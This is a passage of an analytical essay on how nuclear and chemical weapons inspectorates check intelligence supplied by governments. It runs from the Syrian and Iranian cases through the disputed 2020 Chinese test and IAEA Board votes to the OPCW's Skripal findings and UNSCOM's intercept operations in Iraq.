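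The particles alone could not have supported this conclusion. They showed that processed uranium had been at the site, but the building's size, layout and water supply suggested a reactor, and some of that evidence came from other states. Maslov and Ustinov are therefore right that the case depended on third-party information. But they give too little weight to the particles, which meant Syria had to account for uranium at what it called an ordinary military building. Uranium is also hard to get rid of. In 2024 Syria let inspectors sample the three related places, and the agency found processed uranium at one of them, some 17 years after the raid.

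### A graph without a history

The graph that reached the Associated Press in November 2012 gave inspectors much less to work on. Labelled in Persian, it showed a calculation of the energy and power of a nuclear explosion over time. It didn't name a building to visit or a material to sample. Amano refused to say whether the agency had seen it. Hibbs believed that the staff had already argued about whether it was genuine and what it implied.

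Outsiders could at least check the graph's physics. Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, soon pointed out that its curves for power and energy disagreed by several orders of magnitude. This serious error did not establish where the graph came from, because a forger, an Iranian student, or an engineer who had mislabelled an axis might have made it. A correct graph would have been no easier to attribute, since the physics is the same in every country.

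Hibbs thought the graph could add nothing to the case against Iran because nobody outside knew enough about it. He also explained why secret documents are harder to handle than public information. If the agency doubts an entry in an open database, it can write to the people who run the database, but if it doubts a secret document, it usually has to go back to the government that supplied it, whose claim the agency is trying to check.

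The agency never published a verdict on the graph, so the public doesn't know how long the check took or whether the staff finished it. In 2015 the agency found that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers, but that finding did not show who had drawn the graph.

### Four places in Iran

The Iranian files that Israel gave the IAEA in 2018 were also documents, but some of them pointed to specific places. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), published by FDD, a Washington research group that had opposed the nuclear deal, reports that Israel took 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Israeli officials estimated that this was 20 to 50 per cent of the archive. The agency therefore had only part of the archive, in this case because of what Israel's agents could carry as well as what its government chose to pass on.

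When Netanyahu complained about the agency's inaction in his September 2018 speech, he also named a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and said that Iran was already emptying it. Satellite images appear to confirm that the clearance began that summer. Inspectors took the six samples there in February 2019. FDD argued that the agency was moving too slowly and that its leaders seemed reluctant to find anything that might endanger the nuclear deal. According to Maslov and Ustinov, Amano's position was that the agency sent inspectors only when needed.

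Both had a reasonable argument. If an agency immediately inspects every site it is told about, whoever supplies the intelligence can direct its inspections, but spending months on vetting gives the accused time to clean up. At Turquzabad, the delay did not prevent detection because the clean-up left uranium particles behind.

In 2019 the agency also asked Iran about three other places. According to an IAEA report (2025), it gave Iran "detailed information" about the basis for its requests, which was an improvement on 2008, when Iran could only take notes from slides. Iran objected that it had no obligation to answer papers based on what it called the intelligence services' fabrications, and for months in 2020 it refused access to two of the sites. In June the Board voted to call on Iran to let inspectors in, with Russia and China against. It was the Board's first vote on a safeguards matter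 in almost ten years. Inspectors took their samples in August and September, more than two years after Israel had announced the archive.

The agency took much longer to reach its conclusions. In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, which the Secretariat delivered on 31 May 2025. Shortly afterwards the Board voted against Iran, and then Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The table lists the main findings.

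| Site | What the agency concluded about it | Samples in this inquiry | Uranium particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009 to 2018 | 2019 | Found; still unexplained |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999 to 2003 | 2020 | Found; still unexplained |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in 2003, in preparation for using neutron detectors | 2020 | Found; Iran gave a possible explanation |
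| Lavisan-Shian | Work with undeclared uranium metal on neutron initiators, 2003 | None | No new samples |

The Secretariat judged that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Many of the findings were old, but the conclusions were firmer than before. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the agency found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme.

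The samples support some of the table's four entries better than others. At Varamin they confirmed that uranium had been present at a place where documents and satellite images indicated a uranium plant. At Marivan the particles were weaker evidence, because Iran said that people from another country had once run a mine there, and in 2023 the agency accepted this as a possible source. The agency still kept its conclusion about the explosive tests, so that conclusion must rest on something other than the uranium.

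Lavisan-Shian is the hardest case for inspectors to check. Iran had razed the site by early 2004, and the IAEA saw no value in sampling it again. Yet the agency's finding most specific to weapons concerns this site. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) treats the four sites and the missing nuclear material together, and Iran International notes that the analysis highlights the production of neutron initiators at Lavisan-Shian. The agency had reached no conclusion about initiators in 2015 but had reached one by 2025, although no inspector had been able to examine the workshop.

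It is uncertain how much of the assessment came from Israel. The Jerusalem Post reported that much of it rested on evidence from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In the introduction to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the Secretariat wrote only that it had evaluated all the safeguards-relevant information available to it. That wording does not distinguish what inspectors found from what Israel provided.

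In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran instead blamed sabotage or some other malicious act for the contamination. Sampling alone could not exclude this, because a laboratory can identify uranium but not the person who left it. The explanation is still hard to believe, because saboteurs would have had to contaminate more than one site, and sabotage would not explain why Iran emptied the warehouse at Turquzabad just before inspectors came.

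The Iranian sites are the best example of the middle view in practice, because tips led to access and inspectors then found uranium. They also show how an agency can go further than that view allows. Once samples had confirmed part of the Israeli file, the rest became more believable, and the Secretariat reported conclusions from both parts in the same firm tone. Partial confirmation is a fair reason to trust a source more, but it does not confirm the claims that were not sampled, particularly if the supplier chose which pages to hand over.

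### A network with its own sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, can watch for nuclear tests without waiting for a tip. It has 307 certified stations and laboratories out of a planned 337, which monitor vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it.

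On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces the speech in full and contains no evidence for the claim.

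The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. On the date in question it had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. China's ambassador in Vienna promptly cited the statement as a refutation in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

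Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a magnitude, 2.75. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that its network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said it was not possible to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

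The two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread. A network that cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes could miss a smaller one, especially if somebody had tried to muffle it. China nevertheless treated the absence of an identified test as evidence that there had been none. The second statement was more useful because Floyd gave the times and coordinates of the weak signals and said plainly that they were inconclusive.

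The American evidence came from the same network. Yeaw told the conference on 23 February that a station in Kazakhstan had picked up "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals did not look like those from mining. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's system. Yeaw described a single explosion, whereas Floyd had listed two events about 60 kilometres apart. Signals this weak give only rough positions, so the distance may reflect measurement error.

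Other experts could therefore look at the same signal. An explosion pushes outward and tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake's slipping fault produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation quoted in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), found the pattern of an explosion but warned that natural earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that a natural event was still possible.

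Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked in the network's recordings for events that the standard method might miss. That method looks for a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead used 76 known events in the region as templates and searched three days of data for signals with similar shapes, which can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. The search found 30 small events, while the official bulletin had listed one. Most occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. The event in the bulletin was too strong to be the alleged test, and Kitov did not identify any of the others as a test.

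Kitov also estimated that the official bulletin for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold change in ground motion, so a magnitude 2.75 event moves the ground about one-eighteenth as much as a magnitude 4 event. The template search works best close to an earlier event and might miss an explosion somewhere new.

Satellite pictures did not help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of one group of tunnels at the test site from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test deep in a tunnel might leave nothing to see.

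The size of any explosion is just as uncertain. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study that found decoupling had cut the apparent yield of a test in salt by a factor of up to 70, but would cut it by a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. At a factor of 40, a 400-tonne test would look like a 10-tonne one. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Estimates of the yield from the same signal would therefore differ widely depending on which account is right.

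American scientists are still trying to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and on 30 September 2026 they set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that the United States accuses China of hiding.

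Because the CTBTO made the recording with its own sensors, nobody had to wonder whether the accuser had tampered with it, and the United States could discuss it without exposing a secret source. The IAEA had faced both difficulties over Iran. The recording had also been made at the time and was still available five and a half years later, unlike the building at Parchin. But it did not establish what had happened. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to do that, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. A closer station would improve future recordings but not the one from 2020.

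### What makes a claim checkable

Claims about nuclear material are the easiest to check, because uranium lasts and independent laboratories can measure it. Claims about places are the next easiest, if inspectors get in before the accused has finished altering the site. An explosion or a test leaves less evidence, so checking it may depend on whether instruments were already running nearby.

Documents without originals are much harder to check. Inspectors can compare them with other records, visit the buildings they mention and test the physics they describe. These checks sometimes expose a forgery, as they did with the Niger letters, but a well-informed forger could produce a document that passes them all.

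Intentions are even harder to check, though the aluminium tubes show that inspectors can sometimes test a purpose if it requires particular equipment. Under safeguards law, inspectors often do not need to establish intent. A state that hides uranium breaks its agreement whether or not it wants a bomb, so the agency could report undeclared material at Varamin without proving what Iran's leaders meant to do with it.

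If the agency followed the middle view strictly, it would have to write its reports differently. In 2025 it could have stated the findings from its samples as its own and attributed to the documents anything it learned only from them, including most of its conclusions about the neutron initiators. Governments that wanted a firm verdict would have found such a report less satisfying. The report might also have understated Iran's guilt, since some of the claims nobody could check may have been true.

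## Whether an accusation persuades more when an international body makes it

Governments press the IAEA for firm verdicts because they expect others to believe the agency more readily than the United States or Israel. Passing evidence confidentially to an international body can spare a state the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, but the state gains little if other governments do not believe that body.

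### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has a secret weapons programme. A rival then accuses it. The observer knows from experience that this rival accuses every guilty state and half of the innocent ones.

If 300 of 1,000 states in the same position are guilty, and the rival accuses all 300 along with 350 innocent ones, then 300 of the 650 accused states are guilty. The accusation should therefore raise the observer's belief that an accused state is guilty from 30 to 46 per cent.

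Suppose an international agency now examines the charges and endorses 80 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. It would endorse 240 charges against guilty states and 35 against innocent ones. Its endorsement should therefore raise the observer's belief that an accused state is guilty to 240 out of 275, or 87 per cent.

A less strict agency might endorse 95 per cent of the true charges and 90 per cent of the false ones. It would then endorse charges against 285 guilty states and 315 innocent ones, and its endorsement would raise the observer's belief that an accused state is guilty only to about 48 per cent. This agency confirms more of the true charges than the strict one does, but its endorsement adds almost nothing to the credibility of the rival's accusation.

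Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, gives the same answers more quickly. The observer starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the state is guilty. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the state is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if the state is innocent. The rival's accusation multiplies the odds by 2 and the strict agency's endorsement multiplies them by 8, which raises the odds to 48 to 7. The obliging agency's endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

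An endorsement therefore persuades only to the extent that the agency is ready to refuse charges, and the charges it refuses must be mainly false ones. An agency that refused nine charges in ten at random would look strict, but its endorsement would leave the observer's confidence that a charge is true at 46 per cent.

Observers also learn from a refusal. The strict agency turns down 60 true charges and 315 false ones, so its refusal should lower the observer's belief that the charge is true to 16 per cent, well below where it stood before the rival spoke. An accuser who goes to such an agency therefore risks ending up worse off, and may withhold its weakest charges. The agency would then refuse few charges, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from an obliging one.

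An agency's refusal to endorse an accusation is little evidence against it if the agency could not have told that the accusation was true. The CTBTO's data on China's alleged nuclear test in 2020 were inconclusive, so they should hardly change an observer's view of whether the test took place.

The example assumes that the observer knows how often the agency endorses false charges. Observers actually have to guess, and they learn most from refusals that were hard for the agency to make, such as its rejection of the Niger letters when the United States was about to go to war. Their guesses can differ, so a government that considers the IAEA strict would become 87 per cent sure of the charge after reading its report, while one that considers it obliging would stay near 48 per cent. An endorsement should therefore have the most effect on governments that trust the agency but not the accuser.

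The agency may also be stricter with some kinds of evidence than with others. It could be several times more likely to endorse a false accusation based on documents the rival selected than one based on uranium the agency sampled itself. A reader who has seen its careful work on samples might wrongly give its judgements about documents the same weight.

### Second opinions on going to war

Political scientists have studied endorsements mostly at the UN Security Council, where governments seek approval for using force. Alexander Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asked why the United States went to the Council before driving Iraq out of Kuwait, when it could have acted with a few allies. Thompson argues that going through the Council is slow and restrictive, and that a government with limited aims can accept this more easily than one with large ambitions. Foreign leaders therefore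 take the choice as a sign of limited aims. Foreign publics, who know less about the policy, learn from the Council's approval that countries with different interests find the policy acceptable.

Terrence Chapman (2007) argues in *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* that citizens learn most when approval comes from a body whose members were inclined to object. They learn little from the opposition of members who object to nearly everything. By the same reasoning as with the two agencies, Russian and Chinese votes against Iran would be better evidence than American ones, because the United States would probably have voted that way in any case.

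In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005), Erik Voeten argues that governments go to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of a military action, and doubts that they want a judgement on the merits. If the great powers agree to the action, no important state regards it as a threat worth resisting. If Voeten is right, a government could welcome the Council's approval without becoming any surer that the accused state was guilty.

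Some evidence suggests that an international body's support affects public opinion. Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, studied American military disputes between 1945 and 2001. They found that the president's approval rating rose by as much as nine points more when the Council supported the use of force. Support from regional organisations had no comparable effect. The study was observational, so the Council may simply have been more willing to support actions that Americans would have liked anyway.

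Survey experiments can avoid that problem by varying only the endorsement. Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) did this with American respondents in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*. International endorsement raised support for a military operation, particularly among people who had little confidence in the president. This fits the idea that an endorsement helps most when the audience distrusts the person making the case.

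But most of this research measures support for using force, not belief in an accusation. Someone may support a war more readily after a UN vote because allies will share the burden, or because the war now seems lawful, without being any more certain that the charges are true. In a closer test for the IAEA, researchers would show people an accusation with or without an agency's endorsement and ask how likely they thought it was that the state was guilty. They would also tell some of them that the agency had rejected other charges. If the Bayesian account is right, those people should find the endorsement more convincing.

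The effect of an endorsement also depends on the audience. The IAEA's reports go first to diplomats, some of whom have seen their own country's intelligence. These diplomats might learn little from the agency's endorsement of an accusation but still find it useful, because it lets them support a measure at home or abroad without appearing to follow Washington.

### The Board's votes on Iran

The Board of Governors' votes on Iran give a rough record of whom the case has persuaded. The Board usually votes in closed session, so the counts tend to come from diplomats who ask for anonymity, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The table lists the recorded votes, starting with the first finding of non-compliance. Some rows add up to fewer than the Board's 35 members because some members were absent or had lost their vote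 by falling behind on their dues.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| November 2009 | Urged Iran to stop building the Fordow plant | 25 | 3 | 6 | For |
| November 2011 | Expressed concern after the annex on weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 | For |
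| September 2012 | Criticised Iran's lack of cooperation | 31 | 1 | 3 | For |
| June 2020 | Called for access to two sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | Against |
| June 2022 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | Against |
| November 2022 | Rebuked Iran over the same inquiry | 26 | 2 | 5 | Against |
| June 2024 | Censured Iran over the same inquiry | 20 | 2 | 12 | Against |
| November 2024 | Asked for a comprehensive assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
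| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025 | Demanded information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| June 2026 | Demanded cooperation and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

(The gap before the 2020 vote was a little under eight years, shorter than the "almost ten" that Maslov and Ustinov give.)

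Iran treats the size of these majorities as a measure of how strong the case against it is. After the November 2024 vote, its ambassador pointed to the resolution's "low support" compared with earlier ones, according to SpaceWar. Its mission in Vienna called the June 2026 result "a shaky vote", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution*.

Support fell from 32 votes in 2011 to 19 in 2024, but the fall was not steady and has partly reversed. The Board still voted 30 to 2 in June 2022. No more than three states have ever voted against Iran's critics, and most of the change has been in abstentions. Russia and China can't explain the steepest part of the drop, because they voted against in both June 2022 and June 2024, while votes in favor fell by ten.

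The resolutions also differed in substance, and states find it easier to vote for an expression of concern than for a finding with legal consequences. Support fell much less between votes on similar questions. The finding of non-compliance won 22 votes in 2005 and 19 in June 2025 (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). The decision to go to the Security Council won 27 votes in 2006 and 23 in 2026, and two of the four lost votes were Russia's and China's.

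The US Mission in Vienna's tally for September 2005 does not list either of the two countries among the 22 states in favour, but both joined the majority the following February. On Chapman's reasoning, the February vote was the more informative one, because both had been reluctant and both had dealings with Iran to lose. The Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune contrasts their recent opposition with their "affirmative votes" in 2005 and 2006, but it appears to be right only about 2006.

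Governments do not seem to have voted mainly on the strength of the evidence, since support was greater when the agency relied more on one state's documents. In November 2011, ten days after Amano's report, 32 states backed a resolution, according to Radio Zamaneh's *IAEA approves resolution regarding Iran*. At that time the agency's account of the warhead depended heavily on those documents. By June 2025 the agency had found uranium in its own samples, but that month's resolution got 19 votes. Part of the September 2026 complaint, that Iran was keeping inspectors out of bombed nuclear sites, needed no intelligence from other governments, yet that resolution won nine fewer votes than the one in 2011.

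The record also gives little support to Maslov and Ustinov's view that disputes over third-party information undermine the agency's credibility. Seven states, including India, Pakistan and South Africa, abstained in the June 2020 vote over sites that an archive stolen by Israel had brought to the agency's attention. That was one more than in the 2009 vote, which concerned a plant whose existence Iran had admitted.

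Much else had changed between these votes. The Arms Control Association reported that all six powers negotiating with Iran, including Russia and China, sponsored the September 2012 resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes the nuclear deal of 2015, the American withdrawal in 2018, Iran's growing breaches of the deal's limits, and the return of UN sanctions in 2025. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had much less reason to cooperate with Western governments. A state could believe everything in the agency's reports and still abstain because it blamed Washington for the collapse of the deal.

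A country's vote is only loosely tied to whether it believes the accusation. Ecuador voted for the resolution in 2005, voted against in 2011, and abstained in 2012, which the Carnegie Endowment linked to its quarrel with a Western power over "a totally unrelated affair". In June 2025 it was again one of the 19 countries in favour, according to *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). Niger abstained in 2020. Its army took power in 2023 and moved closer to Russia, and in November 2025 Niger voted against, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Cuba's opposition in 2011 was partly about evidence, since Havana Times reports that Cuba recalled the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

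The Board's membership also changes, because the General Conference elects 22 of the 35 members for two-year terms, half of them each year. The states that voted in 2012 were therefore often not those that voted in 2024. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists the 13 cosponsors that the four sponsors thanked in September 2026, and most were Western countries or close partners. The rise from 19 to 23 votes could reflect a friendlier membership as much as new alarm about Iran.

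The votes are therefore poor evidence of whether the agency has kept its credibility. They do show that it can still assemble a majority against Iran, but no longer one that includes Russia and China. Their absence matters more than the total. After the 2006 report, the Security Council adopted a series of binding resolutions, several with sanctions. After the 2026 report, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Moscow and Beijing could veto any measure (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). As of November, the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

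An audience may also believe more than the body has endorsed, as the June 2025 vote illustrates. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, and that a finding of non-compliance does not establish that a state has a weapons programme. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and Alvira cites reports that Israel timed the attack to follow the resolution and used the resolution to justify war. Alvira also wants people to distinguish the Secretariat's technical work from the Board's political decision. That is sensible, but both bodies are part of the IAEA, and newspapers tend to report the decisions of both as the agency's.

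### Naming the poison and naming the poisoner

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA's counterpart for the treaty banning them, has sometimes kept the two questions further apart. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Within days the British government said the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and that Russia was very probably responsible. Russia denied it.

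Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the chemical. An OPCW team took blood samples from the victims and other samples from Salisbury, and sent them to independent laboratories. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification and added that the chemical was of high purity. It did not say who had made or used the poison. The week before, the chief executive of Britain's military laboratory had said on television that the laboratory had not identified the source either. The government had based its conclusion about Russia on the laboratory's results combined with intelligence and other evidence.

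So the OPCW endorsed the part of the accusation it could test, and Britain remained responsible for the rest. The day after the OPCW reported, Britain published a letter to NATO that disclosed some of its intelligence, including a claim that Russia had tested delivering nerve agents by smearing them on door handles. Other governments could judge that claim knowing that it came from Britain rather than the OPCW.

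The timing of the expulsions suggests that an accuser can be believed without an international body's support. By the end of March, about two weeks before the OPCW published anything, more than 20 governments had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. Most of these governments were allies or partners that trusted British intelligence and had their own reasons to suspect Russia. The OPCW's finding came too late to decide their response. It was more useful against the suggestion that Britain had misidentified the poison or made it up.

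Russia disputed even a finding about chemistry. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different substance, an incapacitating agent called BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories' work. It could answer so specifically because it knew how the samples had reached the laboratories. The IAEA could not have answered Iran's questions about the laptop documents in the same way.

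The OPCW did much the same in 2020, after the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and went to Berlin for treatment. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent. The OPCW took its own samples and confirmed in October that Navalny's blood and urine contained a nerve agent related to the Novichoks on the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. It again left governments to say who was responsible. Later that month, the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute.

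This division of labour suits a crime that leaves a chemical in the victim's blood, but it would have been harder to apply to the Iranian warhead drawings. A government that hoped someone else would make the accusation also gets only part of what it wanted, and audiences that distrust that government may accept the chemical findings but reject the accusation.

In Syria the OPCW went further and identified who was responsible. At first its investigators established only whether chemical weapons had been used, while a separate body set up with the United Nations identified the perpetrators. Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The team created for this work reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe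 the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia and Syria rejected the finding and the team's authority to make it. A year later the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights.

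## What receiving intelligence costs the agency

An inspectorate that accuses a state may lose that state's cooperation, whoever supplied the evidence. Taking intelligence from governments adds four risks, which critics tend to group together as a loss of independence. The inspected state may deny inspectors access to sites. A few suppliers may in practice decide what the agency investigates. Inspectors' confidential findings may reach a foreign intelligence service, and members that are neither accuser nor accused may lose trust in the agency.

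An agency can suffer one of these losses without the others. When the IAEA followed up on the archive Israel stole, it gave Israel some influence over its agenda but still got inspectors into Iranian sites. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) suffered all four losses. The Security Council had created it in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles.

### What governments gave UNSCOM

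When UNSCOM began work, its executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, asked some 185 countries what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and about 35 answered. UNSCOM had expected to check a list that Iraq provided, but by the summer Iraq was plainly holding things back. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to set up a unit for handling outside information. He described the unit's sources to the Yale-UN Oral History (1998).

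The US Air Force flew U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft over Iraq for UNSCOM at American expense. UNSCOM sent Washington lists of targets, and American analysts examined the film before giving UNSCOM prints and written reports. UNSCOM gradually came to depend less on these analysts by bringing in photo interpreters from other countries and obtaining the film as well as the prints. In 1995, with American consent, it took rolls of film to Israel, where analysts had more practice at finding mobile weapons.

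American officials were more guarded with what were evidently satellite pictures. They let UNSCOM's planners study the pictures but not keep them, and at first showed them only to American planners. Ritter says that UNSCOM staff threatened to stop using the pictures unless everyone could see them, and that Russian and French planners later saw them too. UNSCOM made its own requests and could get a second opinion, so one state could supply much of its intelligence without choosing UNSCOM's targets.

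UNSCOM had less control over what reached it from Israel. The Israelis had been giving information to Washington, hoping it would reach the inspectors. According to Ritter, American rules forbade passing it on unless the United States could confirm it from its own sources, so it piled up in Washington. From 1994 Ekeus authorised Ritter to deal with Israeli intelligence directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel Aided UN Inspectors in Iraq*.

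UNSCOM's inspectors also gave information to governments. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain, called Gateway, that briefed inspectors before they entered Iraq and questioned them when they came out. The inspectors' accounts went to the four governments, whose analysts sent assessments back to UNSCOM. Ritter thought the secrecy around Gateway was absurd because the Iraqi embassy was just across a lagoon.

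Governments also seconded and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Ewen Buchanan, who joined in 1995 after UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find someone, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that most of the staff had come from governments in a similar way. Even honest staff could have reason to keep their home governments happy. Many had skills that the UN could not easily have hired elsewhere.

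### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

In 1995 Ritter proposed that inspectors carry radio scanners into Iraq. The units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. The Washington Post reconstructed what followed in an article of 8 January 1999. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces the article for a mailing list.

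Inspectors recorded the traffic on commercial equipment and had the recordings carried by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. They caught warnings that a team was on its way and orders to hide material, but the decoding took too long for them to act on these that day. They did learn how Iraq hid things. Ekeus said that in early 1997 he had told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. In a press report carried by Global Policy Forum, Ritter maintained that his team would "dump" anything about Saddam's personal safety.

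In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, for disputed reasons. American officials said that Ekeus and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, had feared for the safety of any inspectors caught with the scanners. Ritter said that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get control of the results. He was not a neutral witness, since he resigned that August after Washington cut off his access to the material.

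Automatic receivers now followed the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and relayed the traffic to its headquarters by satellite. Only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see what came back. The NSA gave UNSCOM only partial transcripts, whereas Israeli analysts had given it complete ones. Washington withheld whatever it judged irrelevant to banned weapons, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was getting everything relevant. Some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw material at the NSA.

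UNSCOM had largely lost control of an operation it had started for its own purposes. It no longer decided what to listen to, and it could not keep the results from a government that wanted Saddam gone.

The story came out in January 1999, three weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq. Drawing on sources in UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the intercepts had helped Washington choose targets (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). According to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, American officials admitted receiving intelligence through the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. The officials blamed Iraq for having the same units guard both its weapons and its president.

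The officials had a point, because anyone listening on those channels for orders to hide missiles would also have heard about Saddam's movements. But this did not explain why Washington, rather than UNSCOM, should decide who kept which part of the material. The officials also said that the extra material had been of little value against the Iraqi government, and if so, the United States had put the inspectorate at risk for very little benefit.

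On 2 March The Washington Post reported a second operation, which was harder to defend. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi plants to its Baghdad office. They had hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that this collection had no connection with banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied any knowledge of it. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

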